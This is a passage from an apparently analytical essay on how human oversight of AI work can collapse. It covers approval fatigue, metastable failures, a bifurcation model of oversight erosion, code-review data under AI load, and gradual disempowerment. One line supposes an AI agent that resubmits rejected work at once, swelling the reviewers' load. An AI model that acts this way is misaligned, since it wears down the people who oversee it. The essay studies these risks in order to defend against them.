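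Tired reviewers may also speed up rather than slow down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex and may eventually lose the skills that review requires. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that mental overload makes people more likely to rely on shortcuts. If reviewers approve without checking, the backlog stays short, so an organisation that monitors only the backlog would miss the loss of control.

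### Computer systems that stay overloaded

The closest demonstrated analogue is the metastable failure, which *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes in large computer systems. A temporary problem overloads a service, and the overload then sustains itself after the problem has gone. The cause is often retries, in which programs that get no answer in time send their requests again. Suppose a service can answer 100 requests a second and normally receives 80. If a brief fault makes every request time out and programs send each one three times, the service receives 240 a second. Most of these time out too, which causes more retries.

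*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 such failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. At least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable failures. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the reports, and engineers recovered from more than half by shedding load. The team also reproduced metastable failures in three test applications.

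Huang and colleagues' terms fit the picture of two folds. They call a system "stable" if its load is low enough for it to recover from any temporary overload, and "vulnerable" if it works normally but a large enough trigger would leave it stuck. In the review example with unread approvals, the team is stable below 56 items a week and vulnerable between 56 and 104. Operators choose to run in the vulnerable range because it is more efficient. For example, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers nine in ten of them, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database.

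In a more recent case, an overload lasted about three hours after engineers had fixed its trigger. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage that began with a fault in the system that directs traffic to a database. Engineers had repaired the fault by 2:25 a.m., but another system, which manages Amazon's physical servers, then had to renew its connections to them. There were so many to renew at once that the renewals timed out before they finished, and the system queued them again. It made no progress until engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting machines at 4:14, and it recovered by 5:28.

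The same dynamics may apply to people. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, thinks that Bronson and colleagues overstated the novelty of their idea, because such problems have long been known in health care and operations research. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) distinguishes failures that persist because load grows from those that persist because capacity shrinks. In the review example, capacity shrinks. An AI agent that instantly revised and resubmitted every rejected piece of work would make load grow too.

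The analogy is weakest for recovery. A restarted computer has an empty queue and works at full speed, whereas exhausted reviewers need rest and inexperienced ones need training. Emptying the queue is also safe only if unreviewed work is blocked by default. If work takes effect unless someone objects, emptying the queue lets it take effect without review.

The analogy still suggests limiting incoming work. AWS plans to do this according to the length of the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for similar limits in patent offices, courts and peer review, on the grounds that hiring raises capacity linearly at best, while AI-assisted submissions can grow at a compound rate.

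### A theory in which failing oversight erodes

Li and Lu (2026), in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems*, propose a fold in oversight as a whole. Their state variable is the variety of behaviour that overseers can tell apart, here called V. It has to cover N, the variety of behaviour that the AI system actually shows. Both are in bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of kinds of behaviour. If N is constant, their equation becomes

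dV/dt = I − (μ + γs)V

I is the capacity that investment adds each year, and μ is the rate at which overseers lose capacity as staff leave and standards go out of date. In the erosion term γs, the switch s goes from 0 to 1 as V falls below N, so overseers who can no longer cover the system's behaviour lose capacity faster.

Li and Lu have not calibrated these quantities on any real organisation, so the values here are made up. Let N be 10 bits, let μ and γ both be 0.1 a year, and let the switch be instantaneous. Above 10 bits, V moves towards I/0.1, and below 10 bits it moves towards I/0.2. With I = 1.5, V is therefore stable at both 15 and 7.5. Oversight fails if I falls below 1, and then returns only if I exceeds 2. The range from 1 to 2 is the hysteresis band.

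Without the erosion term, there would be only one stable level, I/μ, and no hysteresis. Hysteresis also requires the erosion to set in sharply enough. With the values above, the fold disappears if it takes more than about 8 bits of decline for erosion to grow from 10% to 90% of its full strength.

The theory therefore depends on whether overseers who can cover 9 bits out of 10 really lose capacity faster than those who can cover 11. Li and Lu cite emergent misalignment as support, but that is a change in a model, not in its supervisors. Fatigue and lost skill are more plausible causes of declining capacity, though they depend on how much people review and how often they practise, not directly on the variety of behaviour. Failure may also attract resources. If an accident persuaded the organisation to raise I from 1.5 to 2.1, the failed state would disappear.

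Li and Lu say that no deployed system has been measured to meet both of their criteria at once: self-sustaining growth in capability and oversight too weak to hold. Their closest evidence is an estimate for the second criterion. In two trials at medical journals, a single reviewer caught between 21 and 30 per cent of errors. At those rates, missing no more than 5 per cent would take 8 to 13 independent reviewers. Li and Lu counted about 1.3 reviewers per change in four large open-source software projects and concluded that review there falls short by a factor of 4.5 to 9.8.

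If that were the shortfall in their equation, review in these projects should already have collapsed. Yet the four include Kubernetes and PyTorch, which companies around the world still rely on. Perhaps the rates from medical journals don't apply to code, which automated tests also check, or perhaps missing a 5 per cent target doesn't cause any erosion. Li and Lu list long-term stability despite a shortfall as one observation that would refute their theory. Another is a collapse without hysteresis, although that could also mean that the erosion was too weak to produce a fold.

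Li and Lu also argue that the amount of oversight an AI system needs has an upper limit, which depends on the range of tasks it is given and not on its capability. Below that limit, capability matters too. In their formula, a system with about 1,000 possible kinds of behaviour needs 8 bits of oversight at a quarter of its full capability and 10 bits at full capability. Quadrupling the range of tasks would add the same amount. The theory also assumes that a given effort always produces the same amount of oversight. Oversight might keep up if AI tools made reviewers more productive as the systems under review improved, but Li and Lu leave that question open.

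### What happened when review came under load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed, and by April 2026 they had roughly done so. The total number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

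The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Careful review therefore held steady as the load grew, which fits the version of the backlog example without a fold. However, the reviewers never faced the full load. The share of changes that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many changes went without human review by the end.

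The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that many defects never lead to a revert and that the revert rate is a poor measure of how easy the code will be to maintain. People who read less of the code may also notice fewer reasons to revert it.

One measure stayed above its earlier level, as it would with hysteresis, but this could not be tested because the total volume of changes had not fallen back. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes that received a careful human review were finished within about 63 hours. This figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, even though a much smaller share of changes went through careful review.

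Data from other projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that by June 2026 human reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, before coding agents came into use. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less closely, with 46 per cent as many comments per line as in early 2024.

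*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that early in the period it covers, projects merged more than half of AI agents' changes without review. By February 2026 the share was about 12 per cent, slightly below the 14 per cent for changes written by people. This counts against the idea that a lapse in review sustains itself, since these projects restored review without first giving up the agents. It is weaker evidence that the quality of review recovered, because projects still merged agents' changes faster than people's.

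### Losing control without a jump

Control could also decline steadily, with no threshold. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through many small steps, each of which follows from ordinary incentives. This would not require any one breakthrough or a hostile AI system. They think the result could still be an existential catastrophe.

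Loss of control can be hard to reverse even without a fold. If a firm replaces 10 of its 100 specialists with AI each year but can train only 5 new ones a year, reversing two years of replacement would take four years, and reversing six would take twelve. At some point the firm could not survive the wait, and its loss of control would be practically permanent.

A pause in AI progress would help tell the two accounts apart. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress and adoption stopped, a loss of control driven only by them should stop too, while a system that had passed a fold would keep moving towards its new state.

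The two can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes minor disruptions that accumulate and weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The review team from the first example behaves similarly when its workload rises slowly. At 60 items a week, it can absorb a surge of about 267 items. At 90 a week, it still keeps up and its backlog is only 30 items longer, but a surge of 97 is enough to tip it.
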